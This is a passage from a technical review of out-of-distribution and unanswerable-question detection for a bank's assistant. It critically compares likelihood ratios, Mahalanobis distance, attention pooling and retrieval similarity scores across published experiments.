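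Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, show how bad this can get. With long newsgroup posts as the familiar texts and short film-review sentences as the unfamiliar ones, the raw likelihood from Llama 2 7B had an AUROC of 0.008. Nearly every unfamiliar sentence scored as more familiar than nearly every post. They propose comparing two models instead, the original and a version fine-tuned on familiar text:

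$$\log S(x) = \log p_{\text{base}}(x) - \log p_{\text{tuned}}(x).$$

Both models score the same tokens, so most of the effect of length cancels. A high ratio means fine-tuning did little to make the text more probable, which suggests that the text is unfamiliar. On the newsgroup test, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.008 to 1.000.

Like the likelihood ratio, relative Mahalanobis distance compares two densities. If the reference and background vectors are Gaussian, half the relative score equals the log-density under the background minus the log-density under the reference set, up to a constant. The likelihood ratio uses two language models instead of two Gaussians, and these can describe word order and phrasing that a mean and a covariance matrix can't.

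Zhang and colleagues compared the ratio with Podolskiy and colleagues' Mahalanobis method on three collections of requests to assistants. The ratio used Llama 2 7B and no category labels. The Mahalanobis method used labels, and the original study applied it to much smaller encoders, so differences in the results can't be attributed to the scores alone.

| Familiar requests | Raw likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Mahalanobis with category labels |
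|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.960 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| SNIPS, five categories | 0.912 | 0.993 | 0.978 |
| CLINC150, 150 categories | 0.821 | 0.917 | 0.982 |

The ratio did as well as the distance or better when there were few categories, but clearly worse when there were 150. Zhang and colleagues suggest that labels are more informative when there are many categories. A bank with ten kinds of request and no labels could reasonably try the ratio.

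The ratio has the same weakness as relative Mahalanobis distance. Spammers often misspell words on purpose, which makes a message improbable under both models, and the ratio cancels out this shared improbability. On SMS spam, the raw likelihood scored 0.960 and the ratio 0.866. On the Enron emails, the ratio did far better, scoring 0.991 against 0.721 for the raw likelihood.

Short questions are a more serious problem for the ratio. Zhang and colleagues tested MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics, with competition problems as the familiar questions. The ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of 0.214 on reading-comprehension questions and 0.130 on yes-or-no questions, so when a familiar question was paired with an unfamiliar one, it usually rated the unfamiliar one as more familiar. This is possibly because such fine-tuning often trains a model only on the answers,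 which leaves its probabilities for questions largely unchanged.

They therefore let the model answer first. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, MetaMath divided 30 states by 50 and answered 30. The ratio for the answer alone scored 0.638 and 0.614 on the same two sets of questions, and 0.908 and 0.888 for a model fine-tuned on law. None of their other three variants stayed above 0.5 in every test. The ratio for the answer given the question scored higher for the mathematics model, at 0.739 and 0.751, but only 0.392 and 0.131 for the law model.

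A distance takes less compute than the ratio because it needs one pass through one frozen model, while the ratio needs a fine-tuned model and two passes. The answer-based version also requires generating an answer before deciding whether the model should have answered. The ratio makes most sense for a bank that has already fine-tuned a model and receives prompts of more than a few words.

### Broad reference sets and averaged vectors

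All the strong results above use a reference set with a clear theme or format. In one test, *AP-OOD* uses a much broader reference set, the Pile, which mixes web pages, books, scientific papers and code. The Pile is also the training corpus of the model tested, Pythia-160M, a small decoder-only model. The test compares distances with perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text's tokens on average, and with attention pooling, the paper's own method. The table gives AUROC.

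| Unfamiliar texts | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | Perplexity | Attention pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter posts | 0.979 | 0.815 | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| Hospital records | 0.757 | 0.756 | 0.859 | 0.864 |
| Articles on long COVID | 0.755 | 0.706 | 0.895 | 0.918 |
| Company annual reports | 0.547 | 0.594 | 0.483 | 0.681 |
| 4chan posts | 0.353 | 0.393 | 0.651 | 0.880 |
| Average | 0.678 | 0.653 | 0.776 | 0.867 |

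Twitter posts were easy to distinguish from the reference texts, but on 4chan posts both distances did worse than guessing. Averaged over the five sets, Mahalanobis distance missed 76.1% of the unfamiliar texts at the usual threshold. The Pile is so varied that almost any text resembles some part of it. But Pythia-160M is also more than forty times smaller than the smallest LLaMA, so the poor results can't be attributed to the breadth of the Pile alone.

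How each text is summarised probably contributes too. The Mahalanobis score in *AP-OOD* uses the average of all the token vectors in a text. In the paper's toy example, every familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them, however much data the operator collects.

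Attention pooling replaces the plain average with a weighted one. For a learned direction $w$, the token vector $z_s$ gets the weight

$$a_s = \frac{\exp(\beta\, z_s\cdot w)}{\sum_{t}\exp(\beta\, z_t\cdot w)},$$

and the summary is $\sum_s a_s z_s$. Take $w = (1, 1)$ and $\beta = 1$. In a familiar text, the dot products are 2 and −2, so the first token gets 98.2% of the weight and the summary is about (0.96, 0.96). In an unfamiliar text, both dot products are 0, the weights are equal and the summary stays at (0, 0). The two groups are now easy to tell apart. The method learns many such directions from the reference texts, pools the whole reference set in the same way, and adds up the squared differences along each direction. At $\beta = 0$ all weights are equal, and with as many directions as dimensions the score reduces to ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

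In an experiment on the summarisation model that isolated the effect of the weights, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.25 increased the average AUROC on the input articles from 0.841 to 0.990 and reduced FPR95 from 58.6% to 4.0%. The comparison with other detectors favours the new method a little, because the researchers chose its settings by checking detection on a separate set of outside texts. The method also used 100,000 reference sequences, and the researchers warn that some configurations overfit with 10,000. In the Pythia test, attention pooling still missed 55.8% of unfamiliar texts. Someone with a bank of a few thousand prompts has little reason to start with attention pooling.

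Using only the last token is a simpler alternative to averaging. In Xiao and Fan's benchmark, the last token did better than the mean in most cases. One version of Llama 3 scored 0.909 on SMS spam with the last token and 0.724 with the mean. But another version did better with the mean when the familiar texts were Wikipedia entries on athletes, scoring 0.948 compared with 0.754 for the last token.

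### Which contrasts and reference sets favour distance

Two of these studies used the 20 Newsgroups collection and got opposite results. Liu and colleagues used its posts as the reference set and drew the unfamiliar texts from other datasets, and both distances scored 0.993 or more. Xiao and Fan held out the for-sale notices as the unfamiliar texts and used the other 19 groups as the reference set, and the average detector never scored above 0.720. Those 19 groups include discussions of computer hardware, which share much of their content with a notice offering a used disk drive. The result depends less on the collection than on whether the reference set contains text similar to the unfamiliar text.

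Distance works best when the familiar texts share a subject or format and the unfamiliar ones differ in that same respect. Wikipedia entries on schools and on athletes meet this condition, as do banking queries and questions about driving to Las Vegas, but reviews that differ only in opinion do not. A narrow theme isn't enough by itself. The average detector did little better with psychology abstracts as the reference set than with the broader set of 19 newsgroups, perhaps because abstracts from every field follow similar conventions.

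For the bank, a distance score therefore works well for catching prompts that have nothing to do with banking, but it catches banking requests outside the assistant's scope less reliably. Adding more kinds of request to the reference set will probably make it miss more of these, because a missing category is then more likely to resemble a familiar one. Fine-tuning the model on labelled requests should help.

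The bank can copy the design of the near test to estimate the size of the leak without collecting any unfamiliar prompts. It removes one of its ten categories from the reference set, scores that category's prompts as if they were unfamiliar, and repeats this for the other nine. If fraud reports are hard to detect when the reference set contains none, requests to freeze an account will probably be hard to detect too.

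## Whether distance reveals that a question has no answer

Leaving out a category shows the bank how often the detector lets through requests on a missing topic, but not how often it lets through unanswerable questions on a familiar topic, such as the one about the savings rate at the Atlantis branch.

### Five reasons for having no answer

| Reason | Answerable | Unanswerable | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
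| Undefined operation | What is the 6th Fibonacci number? | What is the last Fibonacci number? | The sequence never ends |
| False premise | Why did you change the savings rate in May? | Why did you abolish savings accounts in May? | The bank did no such thing |
| Non-existent entity | What is the currency of Japan? | What is the currency of Atlantis? | There is no such country |
| Future event | What is the capital of France? | What is the capital of France in 2050? | Nobody knows yet |
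| Missing context | What transfer fee does this leaflet give? | The same question about a leaflet that gives no fee | The text lacks the answer |

The question itself can also lack context. *Reverse Question Answering* (2024) gives the example of a question about how many people attended "the annual community festival last year", which nobody can answer without knowing the festival. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) groups such cases by whether the question omits the information, the supplied text omits it, or nobody has it. The paper notes that all three call for abstention but may not look alike inside the model.

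Distance has trouble distinguishing "What is the capital of France in 2050?" from questions that have answers. In a decoder-only model, later tokens can't affect earlier vectors, so the vectors for "What is the capital of France" are the same with or without "in 2050". Only the vectors for "in 2050" and the question mark can change the average. Adding "in 1950" also changes it, probably in much the same direction, but that question has an answer. To be useful, a distance score would have to put the 2050 question much farther out than the 1950 one, although both use an ordinary year in an ordinary sentence. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) similarly reports that angles between embeddings can't separate a factually wrong answer from a correct one with the same vocabulary and framing.

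### Du's matched pairs

Du's pairs are the most direct test of distance on unanswerable prompts. The two prompts in each pair differ in one element. One mathematical pair is "What is the next prime number after 29?" and "What is the next prime number after the largest prime number?" One programming pair asks what `max([3, 1, 4, 1, 5])` and `max([])` return in Python. The first returns 5, and the second raises an error because an empty list has no maximum.

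The models were the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. For each prompt, Du averaged the last layer's vectors over all tokens, subtracted a common mean, and measured the cosine distance to the centroid of the answerable prompts of the same type. The last column of the table comes from a permutation test, which shuffles the labels 5,000 times, rebuilds the centroid each time, and counts how often the gap between the two average distances is at least as large as the observed gap.

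| Prompts | Model | Average distance, answerable | Average distance, unanswerable | AUROC | Shuffles with as large a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 50 pairs | Llama | 0.676 | 1.055 | 0.841 | None |
| | Qwen | 0.652 | 1.042 | 0.782 | None |
| | Mistral | 0.668 | 1.038 | 0.826 | None |
| Code, 30 pairs | Llama | 0.889 | 1.195 | 0.774 | 11% |
| | Qwen | 0.815 | 1.229 | 0.818 | 0.8% |
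| | Mistral | 0.875 | 1.168 | 0.796 | 16% |
| Facts, 10 pairs | Llama | 0.326 | 0.406 | 0.690 | 50% |
| | Qwen | 0.303 | 0.361 | 0.660 | 57% |
| | Mistral | 0.305 | 0.402 | 0.710 | 36% |

The gap for mathematics is clear in all three models. For code, the gap is statistically significant only in Qwen, and for facts it is not significant in any model. Du argues that an undefined operation breaks the structure of a mathematical question, while a future date or an invented country leaves a factual question looking normal.

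The wider gap in layers 2 to 5 came from a separate analysis of 20 mathematical pairs. It peaked at about 1.0 and was 0.44 to 0.48 at the last layer. It narrowed because the answerable prompts moved away from their centroid in later layers, while the unanswerable ones stayed at about the same distance.

Du also compared distance with two methods that read the model's output. Self-consistency generates five answers and measures how much they disagree. On mathematics its AUROC was 0.30 to 0.62, because the models often gave the same wrong answer five times. The other method searches a single answer for words such as "undefined", "cannot" and "TypeError", and scored 0.63 to 0.73. Distance did better than both on mathematics, but the keyword search did better than distance on Qwen's answers to code questions (0.850 against 0.818) and factual questions (0.750 against 0.660).

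These baselines are weak. Self-consistency on factual questions compared the wording of the answers, and its AUROC for Qwen was 0.000, so every answerable question produced more disagreement than every unanswerable one. This is probably because Qwen's refusals all use similar words. Reversing the score would have made it perfect on those 20 prompts. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may well identify an undefined operation more often, which would make the keyword search more accurate.

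Distance could still be useful when a model answers an unanswerable question. Llama and Qwen each invented answers to 10 of the first 20 unanswerable mathematical prompts. "The next prime after the largest prime" and "the value of π for a square" were among the farthest prompts in both models. Qwen pointed out that they were undefined, while Llama made up answers, so a warning before generation would have helped only with Llama for these prompts.

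### A gap that random labels can produce

Some of the gap comes from the design, because the common mean included the unanswerable prompts and each answerable prompt contributed to the centroid. The code experiment, which had its own mean and 30 prompts of each kind, shows the effect of this design.

Because the groups are equal in size, centring gives them opposite centroids, $a$ for the answerable prompts and $-a$ for the unanswerable ones. Suppose every vector has length 1. The average cosine between the answerable prompts $A$ and their centroid is then

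$$\frac{1}{30}\sum_{i\in A}\frac{z_i\cdot a}{\|a\|}=\frac{a\cdot a}{\|a\|}=\|a\|,$$

and for the unanswerable prompts it is $-\|a\|$. The average distances are $1-\|a\|$ and $1+\|a\|$, so the unanswerable prompts are farther away whatever the labels mean. If the 60 vectors point in unrelated directions, $\|a\|$ is about $1/\sqrt{60}$, or 0.13, and random labels produce a gap of about 0.26. The observed gaps were 0.29 to 0.41.

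The permutation test accounts for this bias because it rebuilds the centroid after each shuffle. In the code results, the average distances differ by 1.01 to 1.31 standard deviations, which would be highly significant in an ordinary test on two groups of 30. Yet gaps at least as large appear in 11% of shuffles for Llama and 16% for Mistral. Du attributes this to high variance among the code prompts, but the effect sizes already take variance into account, so the bias built into the design is a better explanation.

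The AUROCs have no such correction. If the distances are roughly bell-shaped, with the spread that the effect sizes imply, a gap of 0.26 alone gives an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.76, so the observed 0.77 to 0.82 is much less impressive than it looks.

By similar reasoning, random labels would produce a gap of 0.08 or 0.09 for facts, where the observed gaps were 0.06 to 0.10. For mathematics, random labels would produce a gap of about 0.06, which is too small to explain the observed gaps of 0.37 to 0.39. A cleaner experiment would compute the centroid from half of the answerable prompts, test on the other half, and take the mean from a separate collection.

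The reported F1 scores are even less informative. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unanswerable prompts caught. Du set the threshold halfway between the average distances of the two groups, which requires labelled unanswerable prompts. Even so, F1 on mathematics was 0.69 to 0.71, and flagging every prompt would have scored 0.67 because half were unanswerable.

The factual result doesn't rule out a signal. Du argues that ten pairs were enough because an earlier run with ten mathematical pairs had given a significant result, but that shows only that ten pairs can reveal an effect as large as the mathematical one. The factual effect sizes were 0.44 to 0.76, and an ordinary one-sided test with ten prompts per group would detect a true effect of 0.6 only about a third of the time. The design probably also accounts for much of those effect sizes, so the true effect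 could be moderate or zero. The layer analysis covered only mathematics, so an early layer could still carry a factual signal.

### Odd wording as an explanation

Du acknowledges that the unanswerable prompts may simply be worded unusually, and the six mathematical pairs printed in the paper support this. All six answerable questions contain at least one numeral, but only three of the unanswerable ones do, because the edit often replaces a number with a phrase such as "the largest prime number". Ranking these 12 questions by how few numerals they contain gives an AUROC of 0.83, about the same as the distance score gets on the full set. Six pairs are too few to settle the matter, but the result shows that a detector might separate the questions with little information about the mathematics.

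The pairs aren't fully matched in length either. "What is 17 multiplied by 19?" has six words, and its partner, "What is 17 multiplied by the current number of moons of Jupiter?", has twelve. The second question also has an answer, since astronomers publish a count of Jupiter's moons.

Two other findings fit the wording explanation. In all three models, 19 of the 50 unanswerable mathematical prompts lay nearer to the factual centroid than to the mathematical one, as one would expect if "the last Fibonacci number" reads more like a trivia question than a calculation. The early peak also fits, because early layers have had little chance to combine words into an overall meaning. Distance scores also respond to unusual language. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) uses a Gaussian score equivalent to Mahalanobis distance to find linguistic anomalies layer by layer.

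Two new kinds of question would show whether distance tracks answerability or wording. "What is 17 divided by 0?" has no defined answer but looks like routine arithmetic, while "What is the smallest prime number?" has an answer but no numerals. The division question should lie farther out than the prime number question if distance tracks answerability, and closer in if it tracks wording.

Larger benchmarks can have the same problem. SelfAware, a widely used collection, contains 1,032 unanswerable questions such as "Did we invent math or discover it?" According to *Abstain-R1* (2026), these come from online question-and-answer sites, while the 2,337 answerable ones come from three existing question sets. The creators chose the answerable questions closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones, but the difference in source was still detectable. Kamiński and colleagues trained a classifier on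 word counts alone, and it separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.94. It did equally well on KUQ, another collection of questions that nobody can answer.

The same method failed on collections of closely matched pairs. Its AUROC was 0.24 on SUM, which makes small edits to mathematical problems, and 0.48 on MuSiQue, which replaces a paragraph needed for the answer with a similar one. Good results from a distance score on SelfAware would therefore prove little, since the score might only be separating forum posts from quiz questions. SUM would be a much better test, and the version used by Kamiński and colleagues has 568 problems, compared with 100 prompts written for one paper.

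Even if a detector recognised the philosophical questions in SelfAware, that would not show that it can tell what the model knows. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) points out that distinguishing such question types mainly requires reading comprehension. It also warns about time-sensitive questions such as "How old is Barack Obama?", which are hard for models to answer but easy to recognise by their form.

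### Names the model has not seen

Agnimo and colleagues ran a larger test of whether distance scores can predict which answers will accept a false premise, using 2,000 prompts per model about things that don't exist. Averaged over three models, the AUROC was 0.35 for Mahalanobis distance, 0.30 for the relative version and 0.36 for a robust version. Answers that accepted the premise therefore usually scored as more ordinary than answers that rejected it.

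Rejections may well have looked unusual because they were rare. The models accepted the premise in 83% to 96% of cases, and the reference set consisted of their answers to similar prompts. Answer length could also contribute, because the scores use the average over an answer's tokens, and averages over more tokens tend to vary less. Longer answers were also more likely to accept the premise, and token count alone predicted acceptance with an AUROC of 0.70.

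The experiment doesn't show whether a prompt about an invented name is farther from the reference set than one about a real name, because every test prompt was about something invented. It does give a reason to check a model's own past answers before using them as a reference set.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, compared prompts about real and invented names directly, though not with a distance. He tested Polish language models of 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on questions such as "Who is …? Answer in one sentence." The names belonged to athletes, writers, musicians and cities. In each group, 42 were famous, 42 real but obscure, and 42 invented. For the last token of each prompt, he measured how evenly activity spread over the units inside a layer. If $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, then

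$$p_i=\frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2},\qquad \text{IPR}=\sum_i p_i^2,\qquad S=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i.$$

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) is high when a few units account for most of the activity, and the entropy $S$ is high when activity is spread across many units. Both can be computed without a reference set. The better of the two separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in every group and model.

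Brzezinka used labels to choose the best layer and measure, but this choice explains only a small part of the result. When he shuffled the labels for athletes and chose again, 95% of the AUROCs were below about 0.71. When he chose the layer and measure on half the names and tested them on the other half, the average AUROC was still 0.93 to 0.97. The averages were lower on two Gemma 4 models, which have no special focus on Polish, at 0.83 and 0.91.

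The signal mostly reflects whether the model has seen a name, not whether the thing exists. Famous athletes were as easy to separate from obscure real ones (0.97 to 1.00) as from invented ones, while obscure and invented athletes were harder to tell apart (0.70 to 0.82). A bank's small branches are probably as unfamiliar to a downloaded model as an invented branch in Atlantis, so this score could flag customers' questions about either. Looking up the name in the bank's complete list of branches would be far more reliable.

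Recognising a name doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Among the famous athletes, the spread of activity in the largest model predicted wrong answers no better than the uncertainty of its first output token did. For short factual questions in general, Agnimo and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance. The activations may still contain the information, since in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) a probe trained on labels separated known from unknown questions before generation with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.95. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a training-free method for the same task.

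### Text and databases that lack the answer

When the answer is missing from a supplied text, the question and the text can each be normal on their own. A whole-prompt score has to detect the mismatch between them in a vector that mostly reflects the text's topic. *LatentRefusal* (2026) describes this difficulty for questions about databases, where the description of the tables takes up most of the prompt and the few cues for refusing are confined to small parts of it.

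*TrustSQL* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2024) tests distance on such questions. Its systems either turn a question into a database query or decline. Half of the test questions have no valid query. One asks which orchestra has the most members when the database doesn't record members. Others ask for something a query can't do or require outside knowledge. A system gets 1 point for a correct query or for declining an impossible question, gets 0 for declining a possible one, and loses points for any wrong query. The table gives average scores in per cent for a fine-tuned T5, an older encoder-decoder model, with penalties of 0 and 10 points per wrong query.

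| Database | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Entropy of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 67.5 / −9.1 | 72.8 / −48.0 | 63.8 / 6.0 |
| University courses | 57.1 / −315.3 | 55.8 / −352.3 | 74.6 / 28.6 |
| Hospital records | 67.6 / 14.1 | 76.4 / −153.2 | 85.3 / 36.1 |
| Many subjects (Spider) | 50.1 / 50.1 | 49.9 / −296.4 | 58.3 / −71.7 |

Declining every question would score 50 on each test, whatever the penalty. With the penalty, the only score in the table above 50 is plain Mahalanobis distance on Spider, which scores 50.1 by declining nearly every question. Every database in the Spider test was new to the system, so the detector probably treated all the prompts as unfamiliar. Without the penalty, distance was better than entropy on flights and worse on the other three tests. The scores also depend on how well T5 writes queries, so they don't measure only how well each method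 detects unanswerable questions.

Agnimo and colleagues provide newer but less direct evidence from tasks in which the model should base its answer on a supplied text. Mahalanobis distance predicted unsupported statements with an AUROC of 0.27. Answer length may again partly explain this result, because longer answers contained more unsupported statements. The test also measured only whether the model kept to the supplied text, which doesn't establish whether the text contained an answer.

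### Where a distance score is worth trying

For a bank, the most promising use of the detector is in a narrow calculator, such as one for loan payments. The reference set would contain ordinary calculations, and the detector might flag a request for the monthly payment on a loan repaid over zero months. The bank would need to test the detector on unusual questions that do have answers, since these could cause most of the false alarms.

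| Reason for having no answer | Verdict on distance | What else the bank could do |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined operation in mathematics | Usable as a weak signal among similar questions | Run the calculation and report any error |
| Undefined operation in code | Unproven | Run the code with a time limit |
| False premise | Unproven | Check the premise against the bank's records |
| Non-existent entity | Unproven | Look up the name |
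| Future event | Unproven, with no sign of a signal so far | Look for dates later than today |
| Information missing from the question | Unsuitable | Ask the customer for it |
| Information missing from the supplied text | Unsuitable when one vector covers the whole prompt | Compare the question with the text |

Distance is unsuitable when the question omits information because the same words can be complete or incomplete, depending on the customer's earlier messages.

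## Measuring how far a query lies from a document collection

Comparing the question with the text is easier if the assistant answers from the bank's documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches a collection for passages related to each question and gives the language model both the question and the passages. The bank can then measure how far the question lies from the collection instead of from a set of ordinary prompts. If the bank withdraws its only leaflet on mortgages, a mortgage question still resembles last year's mortgage questions, but it is far from every remaining document.

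### Scores from a search

Before customers send any queries, the system splits the documents into chunks of perhaps a few hundred words. An embedding model, usually separate from the chatbot and much smaller, turns each chunk into a vector. When a query arrives, the system embeds it too and retrieves the $k$ most similar chunks. As *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) points out, the search returns $k$ chunks even when the answer isn't in the collection, so the system needs a separate score to decide whether to answer.

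Let $s_1 \geq s_2 \geq \dots \geq s_k$ be the similarities of the retrieved chunks. The table shows the usual scores for two invented queries with $k = 3$.

| Score | Formula | Savings query (0.80, 0.79, 0.78) | Sailing query (0.30, 0.29, 0.28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best similarity | $s_1$ | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| $k$-th similarity | $s_k$ | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Gap between ranks | $s_1 - s_2$ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
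| Energy, with its sign reversed | $\log \sum_i e^{s_i}$ | 1.889 | 1.389 |
| Entropy | $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, with $p_i = e^{s_i}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$ | 1.099 | 1.099 |

Energy is a rough measure of how densely passages surround the query. The gap and the entropy can't tell the two queries apart because they depend only on differences between similarities. If the similarities have mean $\bar s$ and a small variance $v$, then

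$$\log \sum_i e^{s_i} \approx \log k + \bar s + \frac{v}{2}, \qquad -\sum_i p_i \log p_i \approx \log k - \frac{v}{2}.$$

Energy is nearly the same as the average similarity, while entropy measures only how uneven the similarities are. A large gap between the two highest similarities may mean that one passage stands out as the answer, but a second copy of that passage reduces the gap to zero.

*Do You Know What You Are Talking About?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested all of these scores except the gap. The tests used two medical collections, a set of 18 textbooks and a set of research abstracts from PubMed. Each test combined 300 questions based on the collection with 300 from another dataset, and $k$ was 32. The table gives AUROC.

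| Questions treated as outside the collection | Textbooks, best similarity | Textbooks, energy | PubMed, best similarity | PubMed, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| General knowledge (WikiQA) | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.991 |
| Indian medical entrance exams (MedMCQA) | 0.946 | 0.949 | 0.829 | 0.744 |
| Medical questions from MMLU | 0.854 | 0.860 | 0.744 | 0.687 |
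| Biomedical yes-or-no questions (BioASQ) | 0.968 | 0.974 | 0.657 | 0.582 |

On general questions, every score except entropy had an AUROC above 0.98 with both collections. Entropy scored 0.70 to 0.75 on those questions with PubMed, and it came last in 12 of the 13 tests. Best similarity probably did better on PubMed because its questions are mostly based on article titles. Each question has one abstract that matches it very closely, and averaging over 32 abstracts dilutes the match.

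The results on medical questions are harder to interpret because Li and colleagues count a question as outside the collection if it comes from another dataset, without checking whether the collection answers it. Medical textbooks probably answer many of the MMLU questions, and experts wrote the BioASQ questions from the biomedical literature, which PubMed indexes. The AUROC of 0.657 may therefore be low partly because the detector correctly accepted some questions that were labeled as outside the collection.

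This labelling also departs from the paper's own definition, which counts a question as within the collection's knowledge if some selection of its documents makes a correct answer more likely. Nobody can compute that over all possible selections and models, so the paper uses similarity instead, which mostly measures topic.

### Past questions as the reference

A similarity of 0.62 has no fixed meaning. Many embedding models learn from questions paired with relevant and irrelevant passages, and some, such as Dense Passage Retrieval, use one encoder for questions and another for passages, as *Multimedia-Aware Question Answering* (2025) explains. A common training loss for one question $q$ with the right passage $p_+$ is

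$$L = -\log \frac{e^{q \cdot p_+}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot p_j}}.$$

Adding the same vector $v$ to every passage multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $e^{q \cdot v}$, so the loss doesn't change. Training makes the right passage score higher than the wrong ones, but the loss doesn't force questions and passages into the same region or make similarities comparable between questions. Models that combine images and text have a related problem. *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (2025) reports that images and text form separate clusters, and removes the offset by subtracting each cluster's mean. The same correction might help with questions and passages, although a constant offset is only part of the difference.

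The bank can avoid the problem by collecting past questions that its documents answer and comparing a new question's score with theirs. Li and colleagues do this with a p-value. If $n$ answerable questions have best similarities $s(q_i)$, their formula amounts to

$$p(q) = \frac{\text{number of } q_i \text{ with } s(q_i) < s(q)}{n+1}.$$

Suppose the bank has 199 such questions and only seven have a lower best similarity than the new one. Then $p = 7/200 = 0.035$, and a system that rejects questions with $p$ at or below 0.05 would reject this one. It would also reject about one in 20 answerable questions. Conformal thresholds use nearly the same count, with a correction that makes the error rate hold for small samples.

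A new service has no past questions, so Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write questions and answers from the documents. In an easy test on general-knowledge questions, best similarity caught more than 99% of outside queries whether they set the threshold on real or synthetic questions. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, found a large difference between real and synthetic queries on the Danish National Encyclopedia, which has about 240,000 articles. Real users typed a median of 5.5 words, often just a topic, while the synthetic queries averaged 10 to 20 words. More than 90% of the synthetic queries needed a language model to rewrite or expand them before they found documents, compared with only 27.8% of the real ones. A service that starts with synthetic questions should replace them with real ones as soon as it can.

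The system can also use the past questions directly as the reference set. It then measures distances between question vectors, which avoids the mismatch with passages. *Knowing When Not to Answer: Lightweight KB-Aligned OOD Detection for Safe RAG* (Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tests this approach in 16 domains, including COVID-19 vaccines and substance use. Each test mixes questions from one domain with an equal number from the others. Mahalanobis distance classified 99.0% of the COVID-19 test questions correctly but only 80.0% of the substance-use ones. Nearest-neighbour distance reached 97.6% on both.

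These questions are far from the document collection, and accuracy dropped on real attacks. The COVID-19 chatbot had received hostile messages from users of 4chan, an anonymous forum, and the researchers labelled 201 of them by hand. Mahalanobis distance classified 76.1% correctly and nearest-neighbour distance 70.6%. Three other rules each reached 76.6%, probably because they rejected nearly every message and about that share was off-topic.

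Retrieval vectors differ from the chatbot's hidden states. The embedding model receives the query without the system prompt or template, and it is trained to match questions with passages instead of predicting the next token. The same distance formulas work on both, but a threshold set on one does not transfer to the other. Using the retrieval vectors also requires less extra computation, because the system already computes them for the search.

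### A near passage without the answer

A passage can be about the same subject as a question and still not answer it. Chen and colleagues show that a test can easily hide this if its unanswerable questions are off-topic. They used the share of a question's words that appear in a passage to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. This share correctly ranked 99.3% of pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions when the unanswerable ones were about something else, but only 57.3%, little better than guessing, when annotators had written them about the same passage.

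Embeddings have a similar problem because each chunk has one vector, whatever the question. *IMRNNs* (2026) notes that a retriever with fixed vectors can't emphasise the parts of a document that matter to a particular query. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) finds that even strong embedding models often miss particular entities and events in short passages. A date is usually a small part of a passage and may have little effect on its vector.

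Suppose a customer asks the bank, "When does the new savings rate start?" The collection has three passages, with invented similarities.

| Passage | Similarity to the question | Gives the date? |
|---|---|---|
| A: "Our new savings rate is 2.5%. It replaces the old rate on all savings accounts." | 0.82 | No |
| B: "How to open a savings account in our app." | 0.70 | No |
| C: "Staff notice: on 1 March, update the fee table, the card limits and the new savings rate (2.5%)." | 0.58 | Yes |

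Suppose also that the system answers if the best similarity is at least 0.62. The best similarity is 0.82 with both $k = 2$ and $k = 3$, so the system answers in both cases. With $k = 2$ it retrieves A and B and gives the chatbot two passages without a date. With $k = 3$ it also retrieves C, and the chatbot can answer correctly.

If the collection held only A and B, the system should decline, but 0.82 is well above the threshold. If it held only C, it should answer, but 0.58 is too low. To get both cases right, a threshold would have to be above 0.82 and no higher than 0.58, so no threshold on best similarity can work, even with a better estimate of what is normal.

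Some questions can only be answered by combining several passages. Chen and colleagues give the example of asking when the director of *Parasite* was born. One passage names the director, Bong Joon-ho, and another gives his birth year, 1969. A search that finds only the first passage has found something relevant, but not enough to answer the question. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (2026) therefore separately measures whether a search finds a marked passage and whether a careful reader could answer the question from everything the search found.

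### What models do with insufficient text

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a live system can use it. Text can be sufficient even if it is wrong, such as an old leaflet with last year's date, so the bank still has to remove outdated documents. Ambiguity can make text insufficient. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country he lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas, but adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille does.

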